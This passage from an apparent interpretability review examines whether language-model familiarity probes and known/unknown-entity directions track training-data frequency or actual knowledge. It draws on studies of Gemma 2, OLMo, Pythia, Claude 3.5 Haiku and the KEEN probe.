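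They then compared five predictors of PopQA accuracy in the largest model: the subject's page views, the answer's page views, the number of passages that mention the subject, the number that mention the answer, and the number that mention both. The number of passages that mention both followed accuracy most closely. The same was true of Pythia 1.4B, OLMo 2 1B and SmolLM2 1.7B, although the counts came only from Wikipedia and these models had also trained on other text.

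This supports Kandpal and colleagues' earlier finding with a cleaner count, but its use for evaluating probes is limited. Gottesman and colleagues show the comparison as accuracy curves and give no coefficients in the text, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage over page views was. They also do not rank the other four predictors, which leaves open whether page views or mentions of the subject predict better. Those two are the natural baselines for a familiarity probe, which gives one score per entity. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer differs between questions about the same entity, and looking it up requires knowing the correct answer.

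Labelling mentions also takes a lot of computation. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. OLMo 3's corpus is about 2,000 times larger, so labelling it at the same speed would take those processors about 28 years. Ordinary web text also largely lacks hyperlinks, the most useful of the three sources. String counts will probably remain the practical choice for large models' corpora for some time.

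### One entity, several names

Even a perfect count of an entity's mentions would combine names that a model may treat differently. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same entity, taken from Wikipedia's redirect pages. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test on PopQA questions, the same model gave inconsistent answers for 23.7% of name pairs. Small differences in spelling or punctuation mattered least, and abbreviations such as "NYT" were especially difficult.

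A probe reads the activations for one name at a time. A low score for "Jack Back" would correctly predict the error, but a researcher who knew only that Guetta is famous and often mentioned would think the score was a mistake. Counting only the name in the question would also lose information. Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with both the name's frequency and the entity's total frequency, and that the total often helped predict accuracy beyond the name's own frequency. A careful comparison with a probe would include both counts.

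### Dates, languages and closed corpora

Page views can also mislead when they come from a different period than the training data. Mozafari and colleagues give Greenland as an example of a place whose popularity may have risen sharply after OLMo's training data ended. PopQA comes with page views collected in 2022 or earlier, so a study that reuses them for a 2026 model misses at least four years of changes in popularity. Recent page views can understate how often someone appears in the training data. A politician who was often in the news in the 1990s may appear in a lot of archived text but have few readers on Wikipedia today.

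Exposure also depends on timing, because a model still in training has seen only part of its corpus. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) therefore counts an entity's occurrences, under all its aliases, only up to the training step of each saved copy of the model.

Page views also differ between the language editions of Wikipedia. A Polish television presenter's page might get many views in the Polish edition and almost none in the English one. The best proxy is probably the count from the edition in the model's main training language. Mozafari and colleagues do not specify which edition they used, which makes their correlations harder to compare with those of other studies.

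Researchers cannot count exposure for most of the models people use, because the training text is secret. Counts from a public corpus could serve as a substitute. The *LMEnt* results offer some support for this, since Wikipedia counts correlated with the accuracy of three models trained on other data, but those models were small and their developers had published what they trained on. Such counts would work worst for entities that appear mostly in text the public corpus lacks, such as licensed archives, and nobody outside the developer could tell which entities those were.

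## Reading training frequency out of a model's representations

A model's activations might show how often a term appeared in its training corpus, even when that corpus is secret. Merullo and colleagues tested this on two OLMo models and GPT-J, whose training corpora are public, so they could check their estimates against real counts. If activations do contain frequency information, a familiarity probe could also be detecting it.

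### Linear relational embeddings

Merullo and colleagues did not look for a frequency signal directly. They measured how simply a model gets from the subject of a fact to its object, such as from France to Paris, and asked whether that depended on frequency. Their tool was the linear relational embedding (LRE), which *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) had applied to GPT-J. An LRE replaces all the computation between subject and object with one affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

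o ≈ W s + b

Here, s is the subject's activation at the final entity token in a middle layer, and o is the last-layer activation from which the model produces its answer.

W and b are derived from the model's own computation on an example subject, such as Spain. W measures how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, and b makes the map exact for that subject. Suppose s and o were single numbers and the model computed o = s². At s = 3 the slope is 6, so the map is 6s − 9, which correctly gives 9. At s = 3.1 the map gives 9.6 instead of 9.61, but at s = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. Merullo and colleagues averaged W and b over eight example subjects for each relation. They also multiplied W by a constant tuned to the relation, because the raw slope tends to be too small. One map can work for a whole relation only if the model's computation is nearly linear across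 that relation's subjects.

Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the model give the same first token. Causality is how often the map, used in reverse, can edit one subject's activation so that the model gives another subject's answer, for example guitar instead of trumpet for Miles Davis. Merullo and colleagues preferred causality because a model can score high on faithfulness just by giving the same token for almost every subject, as early checkpoints do. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports two relations, about years in the lives of US presidents, that had perfect faithfulness only because the model and the map both predicted the space before the year. The corrected scores were 0.74 and 0.79.

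### Frequency thresholds

Merullo and colleagues fitted maps for 25 factual relations and counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. Relations whose pairs appeared together more often had better maps. The maps' causality scores correlated more strongly with average co-occurrence (Pearson correlation of 0.82) than with the subject's own count (0.66) or the object's (0.59).

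Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's pairs co-occurred in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. Smaller models may need more exposure, but three models are too few to establish this.

Eight saved copies of the OLMo models, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens, suggest that map quality depends more on the count so far than on the stage of training. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, very likely had good maps already. Maps therefore do not improve only because the whole model becomes more capable. The evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the models with different counts.

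The thresholds apply to a relation's average co-occurrence count, not to single facts. If one pair in a relation of 100 pairs co-occurs 100,000 times and the rest almost never do, the average is about 1,000. Models can also learn facts from relations far below the threshold. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the star-constellation pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The map for that relation had a causality of only 44%.

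Rohweder and colleagues later found a weaker link with co-occurrence. They fitted maps for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and found a Spearman correlation of 0.46 between faithfulness and co-occurrence, with a wide 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.7. The correlation was 0.57 for object counts and 0.14 for subject counts, the latter indistinguishable from zero with so few relations. They also used faithfulness instead of causality and counted exact names without aliases, so the two studies do not strictly conflict.

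The best predictor of faithfulness in OLMo 3 was a readout of the subject's activation. Rohweder and colleagues gave the model a name followed by "is known for" and used the activation to rank the tokens the model was ready to produce. They checked how high the model's answer to the actual question came in that ranking. This score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although it used no information about the relation. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. How well a map works therefore seems to depend partly on what the activation already contains about the subject, and that is closer to knowledge than a frequency count is.

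### Estimating counts from the quality of the maps

Merullo and colleagues then used the maps to estimate how often a term occurred in training. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the model's probability for the correct answer and several measures of the maps' faithfulness and causality. A comparison version used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. Each test used a relation left out of the forest's training data.

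For the objects of facts, such as The Beatles in "John Lennon was the lead singer of The Beatles", about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, roughly 30 percentage points more than for the comparison version. The mean absolute error was 2.1 in natural logarithms, so a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 8 (e^2.1), versus about 67 for the comparison version. For co-occurrence counts, the forest was barely more accurate than guessing the average.

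The researchers next tested whether a forest trained on one model could estimate counts for another model with a different corpus, adjusting only for the total number of training tokens. The table shows the share of estimates within a factor of ten.

| Count and model tested | With LRE measures | Probabilities and accuracy only | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
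| Objects, OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrence, GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrence, OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

Only the first row shows a clear success. In the other three, the lead over the better baseline was smaller than the reported spread in the scores. Individual estimates could also be far off. Princess Diana's true count was 27,094, but in GPT-J the forest estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

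An estimate that is typically off by a factor of 8 can distinguish a country from a village, but not one footballer from another with a similar number of mentions.

The forest also does not show that activations contain a frequency signal separate from knowledge. It estimated counts for objects and subject-object pairs, whereas a familiarity probe scores the subject. Its inputs were measures of how the model recalls facts, rather than raw activations. The most useful input was a strict measure of causality, which requires the edited activation to make the intended answer the model's top prediction. The forest may simply have estimated exposure from the knowledge that resulted from it.

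### Frequency in the activations themselves

Delisle and Tan (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They used linear regression to predict the logarithm of a token's frequency from the model's activation at that token. Across eight models, the regression explained between 91.5% and 94.5% of the variance. But the test covered tokens rather than entities, and it was fairly easy, because most tokens in the test articles had probably also appeared in the separate articles used to fit the regression. The regression could have learned which individual tokens are common instead of finding a general frequency signal that would also work for new names.

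Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, had Pythia and Phi models regenerate whole names from only the activation at the name's last token and a learned vector that served as the instruction. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. A name's frequency in the Pile, a public training corpus, mattered more for accuracy than its length in tokens. The activation for a frequent name therefore tends to preserve more of the name, and a probe could use this difference even if the model knew no facts about the entity.

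An activation may also reflect how often the model saw a different entity with a similar name. For Rolf Thommessen, a little-known actor, the top token in the readout by Rohweder and colleagues was "whistlebl", probably because a law firm called Thommessen is known for digital whistleblowing. A probe might rate an obscure person as familiar because of a famous namesake, and counting how often the obscure person appears in the training data would not explain the high score.

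### Activation norm

Frequency could also affect a probe through the norm, or length, of the activation vector. The vector (3, 4), for example, has a norm of 5. Doubling every number in an activation doubles the weighted sum that a linear probe computes, so a probe could score frequent names higher just because their vectors were longer.

The idea that unfamiliar inputs produce representations with smaller norms goes back to work on images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then rotated the digits and added noise to the photographs. The more they distorted the images, the smaller the norms became in later layers. The distorted images' activations overlapped less with the directions to which the network's weights respond most strongly. *Do LLMs Really Know What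 They Don't Know?*, which found different norms for different kinds of hallucination, appears to rely on this work for its claim that frequent entities have larger norms. But Kang and colleagues studied image networks and varied how distorted the input was, not how often it appeared in training.

In language models, the evidence that an activation's norm reflects token frequency is weak. Delisle and Tan found that the norm alone explained at most 1.3% of the variance in log token frequency. That figure may be too low, because a few tokens, often at the start of a text, have enormous norms that can distort a linear fit. In Pythia 1.4B, they also measured how far the component that almost completely determines the norm was from its average. This distance had a rank correlation of about 0.55 with token frequency, but −0.62 for tokens in first position. Since the distance doesn't distinguish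 values above the average from values below it, the result doesn't show whether frequent tokens have longer or shorter vectors.

Norms also vary for reasons unrelated to exposure. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that norms in Qwen3 models are higher when the model reasons before answering. Rohweder and colleagues saw unusually large norms in Qwen3 8B when the subject's name opened the prompt. Adding a line break before the name raised the correlation between their readout and faithfulness from 0.34 to 0.66. Researchers who give a probe bare names should therefore check whether the name's position affects the scores.

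### Whether a probe would use frequency

Linear probes can find other information besides frequency at the final entity token. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found that they could also read out the subject's attributes there in five language models. Whether a familiarity probe uses frequency or these attributes depends partly on how strongly the activation encodes each of them.

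Suppose an activation has two numbers, the logarithm of an entity's mentions and the amount the model knows about it. Known entities average (5, 3) and unknown ones (3, 1). The difference of means is (2, 2), and the midpoint scores 12. A village that appears in a million machine-made lists, at (6, 1), scores 14, so the probe wrongly calls it known. Now suppose the model stores the first number at a tenth of the size. The averages become (0.5, 3) and (0.3, 1), the direction (0.2, 2), and the midpoint score 4.08. The village, now at (0.6, 1), scores 2.12 and correctly counts as unknown. A regression could recover the number of mentions perfectly in both cases, but only the first probe relies on it enough to make the mistake. (A probe that first rescaled both numbers to the same range would make the mistake in both cases.)

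Frequency influences some of the answers models give. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* trained small models and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often. This tendency was much weaker when the training text mentioned all countries about equally often, so the uneven counts were a cause. The preference for frequent countries faded with further training but never disappeared. OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters also went through a similar early phase on some tasks. However, the preference might arise when the model chooses its answer rather than in the activation that a familiarity probe reads.

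Removing frequency from the activations would better test whether a familiarity probe depends on it. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, describes LEACE, a method that changes activations so that linear probes can no longer recover a chosen property. If a familiarity probe still worked after LEACE had removed mention counts, it would not need linear information about them. A drop in performance would be harder to interpret, because removing mention counts would also remove some of the variation in knowledge, as comparing only entities with equal exposure does.

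The kind of frequency a probe detects also matters. Co-occurrence is closer than mention count to knowledge of a fact, so mention count is the more serious confound.

A small comparison by Rohweder and colleagues suggests that frequency affects activations even when the model knows the fact. They chose 22 countries whose capital and largest city OLMo 3 named correctly. The map for capitals worked for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset but only five of the 13 less frequently mentioned countries they had added, and the numbers were the same for largest cities. For Ivory Coast and Morocco, the map gave Paris. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten for either relation, so this is only weak evidence that a probe could give two entities different scores when the model answers correctly about both.

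## The known-entity and unknown-entity directions found in Gemma 2

A model's activations can contain familiarity information that the model doesn't use. To test whether Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, uses this information, Ferrando and colleagues changed activations along familiarity directions and observed how the model's behaviour changed. They worked mainly on the 2-billion-parameter version and repeated much of the analysis on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

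### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. An encoder first computes one number for each direction. These numbers are the latents, and a latent counts as zero unless it exceeds its own threshold. With a threshold of 2, a computed value of 1.5 becomes 0, and a value of 3 stays at 3. A decoder then rebuilds the activation x:

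x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + ... + b

Here a₁ is the value of the first latent, d₁ is its direction, and b is a constant vector. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty for each nonzero latent. Because of the penalty, only a few latents are active at once, and people can often tell what a latent responds to by reading the texts that activate it.

Google DeepMind had already trained autoencoders on every layer of Gemma 2, using ordinary text and no labels for known or unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues used labels only afterwards, to search the autoencoders' latents for ones that separated the two groups. The labels therefore have less influence than they do on a trained probe, which can combine thousands of numbers to fit them. But the search would still favour a latent that tracked popularity if popularity separated the groups well.

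### Sorting entities and scoring latents

The dataset contained 34,734 entities from Wikidata: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. The model completed sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and fuzzy text matching was used to check each completion. Entities with at least two correct completions counted as known, those with none counted as unknown, and those with exactly one were excluded.

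This rule is stricter for entity types with fewer attributes. Ferrando and colleagues used three attributes for players (birthplace, birth date and teams) but six for films, including genre and duration. If a model had a 20% chance of guessing each attribute, independently of the others, about 10% of players and 34% of films would count as known.

A latent's separation score is the share of known entities that activate it minus the share of unknown entities that do. For latents that detect unknown entities, the subtraction is reversed. For example, a known-entity latent that is active on 160 of 200 known players (0.80) and 30 of 300 unknown ones (0.10) has a separation score of 0.70.

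Ferrando and colleagues wanted latents that worked for all four types, so they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the types. In this invented example, latent A has the higher average, but they would choose latent B:

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The search also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, which removed any that simply responded to common words. It found one top latent for known entities and one for unknown entities in each model. Both kinds also responded to entities outside the four types, such as companies and museums.

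Popularity could also explain this generality. People write a lot about known players, films, cities and songs, which have few other things in common. Ranking latents by their lowest score across entity types favours whatever the known entities of all types share, which could be popularity as easily as the model's knowledge.

In Gemma 2 2B, separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. This fits the recall experiments, in which early layers assemble the name and retrieve facts about it. But a signal of how often a name appeared in training might also emerge only at this depth, since the model must combine "Michael" and "Jordan" before it can represent how common the full name is.

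### Songs released after the training data ended

Ferrando and colleagues checked the latents on 283 songs released after August 2024, which they took to be the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-entity latents activated on far more of these songs than the known-entity latents did.

| Share of songs on which the latent was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for known entities | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
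| Latent for unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models and too large to be due to chance. Still, in the two Gemma models the unknown-entity latent was inactive on almost half of the songs, although the songs should not have been in the training text. Some titles may have appeared there anyway, because the songs circulated early or an older song has the same title.

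The check shows that the latents work on entities that weren't used to select them. It can't separate knowledge from exposure, because the model lacks both for a song that did not exist during training.

### Steering refusals

The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes declines to answer because it lacks information. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents affect these refusals by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation:

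new x = x + αd

They applied this at the final entity token and at the tokens that close the user's message. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities of each type.

Without steering, Gemma 2 2B refused some of the questions. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types, and steering with the known-entity latent lowered them slightly. The unknown-entity latent also caused refusals about famous people. When asked where LeBron James was born, the steered model replied that it could not provide real-time information such as birthplaces. The autoencoders had been built for the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so chat training seems to have linked refusal to a signal that already existed.

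The values of α were between 400 and 550, about twice the norm of the original activation. If the added vector is at right angles to that activation, the result is √5, or about 2.2, times as long, and only a fifth of its squared length comes from the original. Adding a vector that large might change the answer whatever its direction. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength, but they report the refusal rates only in a chart, without exact numbers.

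In one example, the model's output varied greatly with the steering strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model made up an answer, Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300 it refused to answer, at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and by 1,100 its output was garbled.

A second experiment avoided this problem by removing a direction instead of adding one. For every weight matrix that writes to the activations, Ferrando and colleagues subtracted the part that lay along the unknown-entity direction d:

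new W = W − W d dᵀ

(Here d is a column vector of length 1.) No part of the model could then write along that direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on the direction than the effect of adding a large amount of it.

The effects were weaker in the other two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-entity direction increased refusals and removing it reduced them, but steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce them.

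The latents also had some effect on the model's responses to questions about what it knew. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". "Yes" tended to score higher, even for unknown entities. The unknown-entity latent reduced this gap for known entities, and the known-entity latent slightly increased it for unknown ones.

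### Attention to the name

Steering also changed a step in factual recall. In later layers, some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) copy attributes from an entity's final token to the position where the answer will appear. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in Gemma 2 2B promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promoted "NBA" and "basketball". These heads attended more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones.

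Adding the known-entity direction raised attention to unknown names, and adding the unknown-entity direction lowered attention to known names. Ferrando and colleagues compared each top latent with ten random ones on 100 prompts and counted how often the top latent's effect was significantly larger in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
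|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Only the top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B clearly failed. The second-ranked latent succeeded in nine of ten tests in that model, so the failure may reflect a poor choice of latent rather than a missing mechanism. Steering in the Gemma models was also weaker here, with α at 100.

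Beyond the three causal pictures described earlier, these results raise the possibility that a familiarity signal helps cause correct answers, as well as reflecting knowledge, by controlling how strongly the model retrieves facts about a name. Even a signal that tracks only exposure could do this, since retrieval is more likely to succeed for common names. However, Ferrando and colleagues measured attention in this experiment and did not test whether the answers became more accurate.

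### A latent for uncertain answers

Besides the known-entity and unknown-entity latents, which respond to a name, Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that predict whether the model will answer a particular question incorrectly. They used Gemma 2B IT, an earlier chat model, and read its activations at a token just before the answer, after the model had processed the whole question. They left out refusals and scored each latent by how much its average activation differed between right and wrong answers, relative to the sampling error of that difference. As before, they ranked latents by their lowest score across types.

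The best latent predicted errors on the test questions with an AUROC of 0.73 and an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted errors that are real, with recall, the share of real errors that the latent catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Whether an F1 of 0.72 is good depends on how common errors are. If 56% of the answers were wrong, predicting an error every time would give a precision of 0.56, a recall of 1 and the same F1 of 0.72. AUROC does not depend on the error rate in this way, but popularity alone could also produce an AUROC of 0.73. In the earlier example with 500 questions, page views had an AUROC of 0.76.

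The texts that activate this latent most strongly include a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" and another that a man's condition "was not disclosed". Neither involves an obscure name, so the latent probably responds to missing information in general. It could still activate mainly on questions about obscure entities, but Ferrando and colleagues did not compare its scores with page views. Their results leave out players because the model refused almost all questions about them.

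### Where popularity enters the design

Discarding the middle cases makes popularity a better predictor of the labels. We can estimate by how much using the example with 500 questions. Across its five popularity levels, the chance of a right answer rises from 5% at 100 monthly page views to 65% at a million. Suppose each level has the same number of players, there are three questions about each player, and a player's page views affect the answers only through these chances.

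The known players would then have a geometric mean of about 134,000 monthly page views, and the unknown ones about 770, a ratio of about 174. If players with one right answer counted as unknown instead, the ratio would be about 46. Page views would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.92 if the middle cases were discarded and 0.83 if they were included. A latent that became active at 10,000 views would have a separation score of 0.69, even though it would contain no information about a player beyond page views.

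A high separation score is therefore weak evidence that a latent measures more than popularity. Discarding ambiguous entities is reasonable for the stated purpose of finding clean examples of each group, but it makes the scores unsuitable for comparing knowledge with popularity.

The invented and altered names raise a different problem, which is that the unknown-entity latent could be responding to unusual spellings. Names such as "Michael Joordan" look unusual, and so do the fantasy names in an additional set of sentences written by a language model, such as "Quixium alloy". But the latent was also active on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist, and on "Turquoise Submarine" as the title of a Beatles song. A detector of odd spellings would miss these ordinary words, so these few examples count somewhat against the surface-form account. They don't help separate exposure from knowledge,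 because the training text would rarely contain a made-up song title and the model would also know no facts about it.

Ferrando and colleagues do not control for popularity anywhere in the paper or its 19 appendices. They did not match known and unknown entities on page views or mention counts, or report how well either measure separates the two groups. The closest test, in the last appendix, examines whether the latents merely respond to how predictable a token is from the preceding text. On a sample of web text, the correlations between the latents and token probability ranged from about 0 to 0.067, which they describe as negligible.

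That description may be too strong for the known-entity latents in Gemma 2. They are silent on about 99% of tokens, which keeps any correlation across all tokens low. If a latent were simply on or off, and on for a share p of tokens, then

correlation = d × √(p(1 − p))

where d is the difference in average token probability between tokens with the latent on and off, in standard deviations. In Gemma 2 2B the known-entity latent was active on 0.6% of tokens and had a correlation of 0.067. The square root is 0.077, so d is about 0.9, which is a large difference. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for Gemma 2 9B and only 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B. These are rough figures, because real latents vary in strength when they are on. A link with predictability is also unsurprising, since "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael".

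Even a correlation of zero would not have ruled out popularity, because token probability depends on context. A famous city's name can be hard to predict in one sentence and easy to predict in another, while the city's popularity stays the same.

### Why steering does not identify what a direction stands for

In one hypothetical model, the familiarity direction tracks how often a name appeared in training, and in another it tracks how many facts the model can retrieve about the entity. Developers then train both models to decline questions they would otherwise answer wrongly. Rare names and names with few retrievable facts both tend to lead to errors, so each model learns to refuse when its own signal is low.

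Steering would have the same effect on both models. Pushing the activation towards "unknown" would produce refusals, pushing it towards "known" would produce made-up answers, and removing the direction would reduce refusals. The models would differ only on entities for which exposure and knowledge diverge, such as a village that appears in a million machine-made lists, which the first model would treat as familiar and the second would not. Steering cannot reveal this difference because it replaces the value the model computed for the village with one the researcher chose.

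Philosophical work on representation leads to the same conclusion. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies two criteria for whether an internal state represents something: the state carries information about it, and the system uses that information. Steering is evidence that the model uses the direction. But the direction carries information about both exposure and knowledge, because the two are closely correlated, and steering does not show which information the model uses.

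*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats a direction that steers behaviour as a control handle. It requires more evidence to claim that the model represents a concept, such as effects that carry over to other kinds of data. The directions' transfer from base model to chat model and across four types of entity is such evidence. It makes it more likely that they are a stable part of how the model works, but a direction that tracked only popularity would transfer in the same way.

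Ferrando and colleagues became more cautious about what the directions mean. In one version of their abstract, they wrote that the results show "that models can have self-knowledge", but in the conference proceedings version they wrote only that the results suggest models might. A model that estimated its accuracy from a name's frequency would have a useful signal about its own limits, but this would be weaker self-knowledge than checking which facts it can recall.

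### Known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A similar mechanism seems to exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Haiku by building a replacement model in which about 30 million features, comparable to latents, stand in for the MLP layers. They traced which features influenced which others on single prompts, then tested their explanations by changing the features in the original model.

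Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku refuses by default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the model recognizes an entity, known-entity and known-answer features suppress both groups. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered basketball. Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologized and said it had no record of him. When they activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

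On this account, a made-up name seems unfamiliar without any special signal, because it doesn't switch off the default. The known-entity features receive input from features specific to Michael Jordan. That slightly favours the readout account, because the signal seems to depend on what the model has stored about him. But Jordan also appears very often in training text, and the features specific to him might do little more than recognize his name.

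Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and most effects of the interventions required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from successful cases and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

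Their most useful example for judging familiarity signals is an error Haiku made when they asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their less famous colleagues. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku refuse the Karpathy question too.

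Page views would have led to the same error, because by that measure too Karpathy would be more familiar than Batson. Haiku had learned that Karpathy works on deep learning and used this to make a plausible guess, so the error does not show that the features measure only fame. Even a perfect measure of how much Haiku had learned about him could have failed here, because the question was about a fact Haiku had not learned.

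## Knowledge probes compared with Wikipedia page views

Ferrando and colleagues never compared their directions with popularity, but Gottesman and Geva made that comparison for KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), a probe they presented in November 2024. They found that KEEN's scores followed a model's accuracy about twice as closely as page views did. The models they tested date from 2019 to 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for current models. The comparison is still useful because its result depends heavily on how page views enter the calculation.

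### How the comparison worked

In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, KEEN (the sigmoid probe described at the start) reads the final entity token in layers 23 to 25. Gottesman and Geva rescaled each number in the activation to run from 0 to 1 across entities, then averaged the layers. The rescaling let KEEN use even a weak frequency signal if it helped predict accuracy.

For the labels, Gottesman and Geva extended PopQA's 16 relations to 42, which gave an average of 5.3 questions per entity across the 3,472 entities. They worded each question in several ways and counted the model as correct if it gave an accepted answer to any version.

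They then split the data by entity, keeping all the questions about each one together, with 2,223 entities for training, 555 for choosing settings and 694 for the test. The probe for Llama 2 7B has 4,096 weights, more than the number of training entities, so it could memorize its training labels. If the questions about Napoleon were divided between training and test, the probe could predict the test labels from the ones it had memorized.

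The table shows the Pearson correlation with each entity's accuracy on the test set. The middle column is for a probe of the same form that reads the output of the last attention layer instead.

| Model | Page views | Attention output | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
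| Llama 2 13B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Page views account for 6% to 10% of the variance in accuracy, and KEEN accounts for 34% to 46%. KEEN's share is large given that accuracy on five questions is only a noisy estimate of what a model knows about an entity. If the questions about an entity are independent, chance produces about a third of the variance in Vicuna's accuracy. Even a perfect measure of the model's knowledge about each entity would then correlate with its accuracy at only about √(2/3), or 0.8.

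Gottesman and Geva also tried to predict the share of true claims in biographies the models wrote. Probes trained for this task reached 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B, compared with 0.36 and 0.37 for page views.

A KEEN score of 0.55 for Napoleon predicts that the model will get about 55% of its facts about him right, but it doesn't predict which ones. The score therefore gives little warning of false answers that the model bases on true associations with a famous name.

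### Raw and logarithmic page views

These correlations are an unfair test of page views because Gottesman and Geva used each entity's total without taking the logarithm. Page views are extremely skewed, with a few entities receiving a large share of them. Giordano and Razniewski allowed for such skew by making their popularity groups exponentially larger as popularity fell.

Five invented entities show that skew can even reverse which predictor looks better:

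| Entity | Monthly page views | Logarithm (base 10) | Accuracy | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Novelist | 1,000 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Footballer | 10,000 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Film | 100,000 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Singer | 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The probe score has a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.38 for raw page views and 0.83 for the logarithm of page views. Whether the probe or popularity correlates more strongly with accuracy therefore depends on whether the page views are log-transformed.

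The problem comes from the singer, who accounts for 79% of the variation in raw page views. Next to her, the other four entities are almost indistinguishable. The raw correlation therefore depends mostly on how far her accuracy lies above the average, and the difference between the village and the film barely affects it. On the logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase counts equally. The Spearman correlation is also higher for page views here, at 0.87 compared with 0.76.

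Skew causes a similar problem when researchers average page views. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks PopQA questions by the mean of the subject's and the answer's page views. If a novelist has 1,000 views and her country has 1,000,000, the mean is 500,500, and the question counts as popular almost entirely because of the country.

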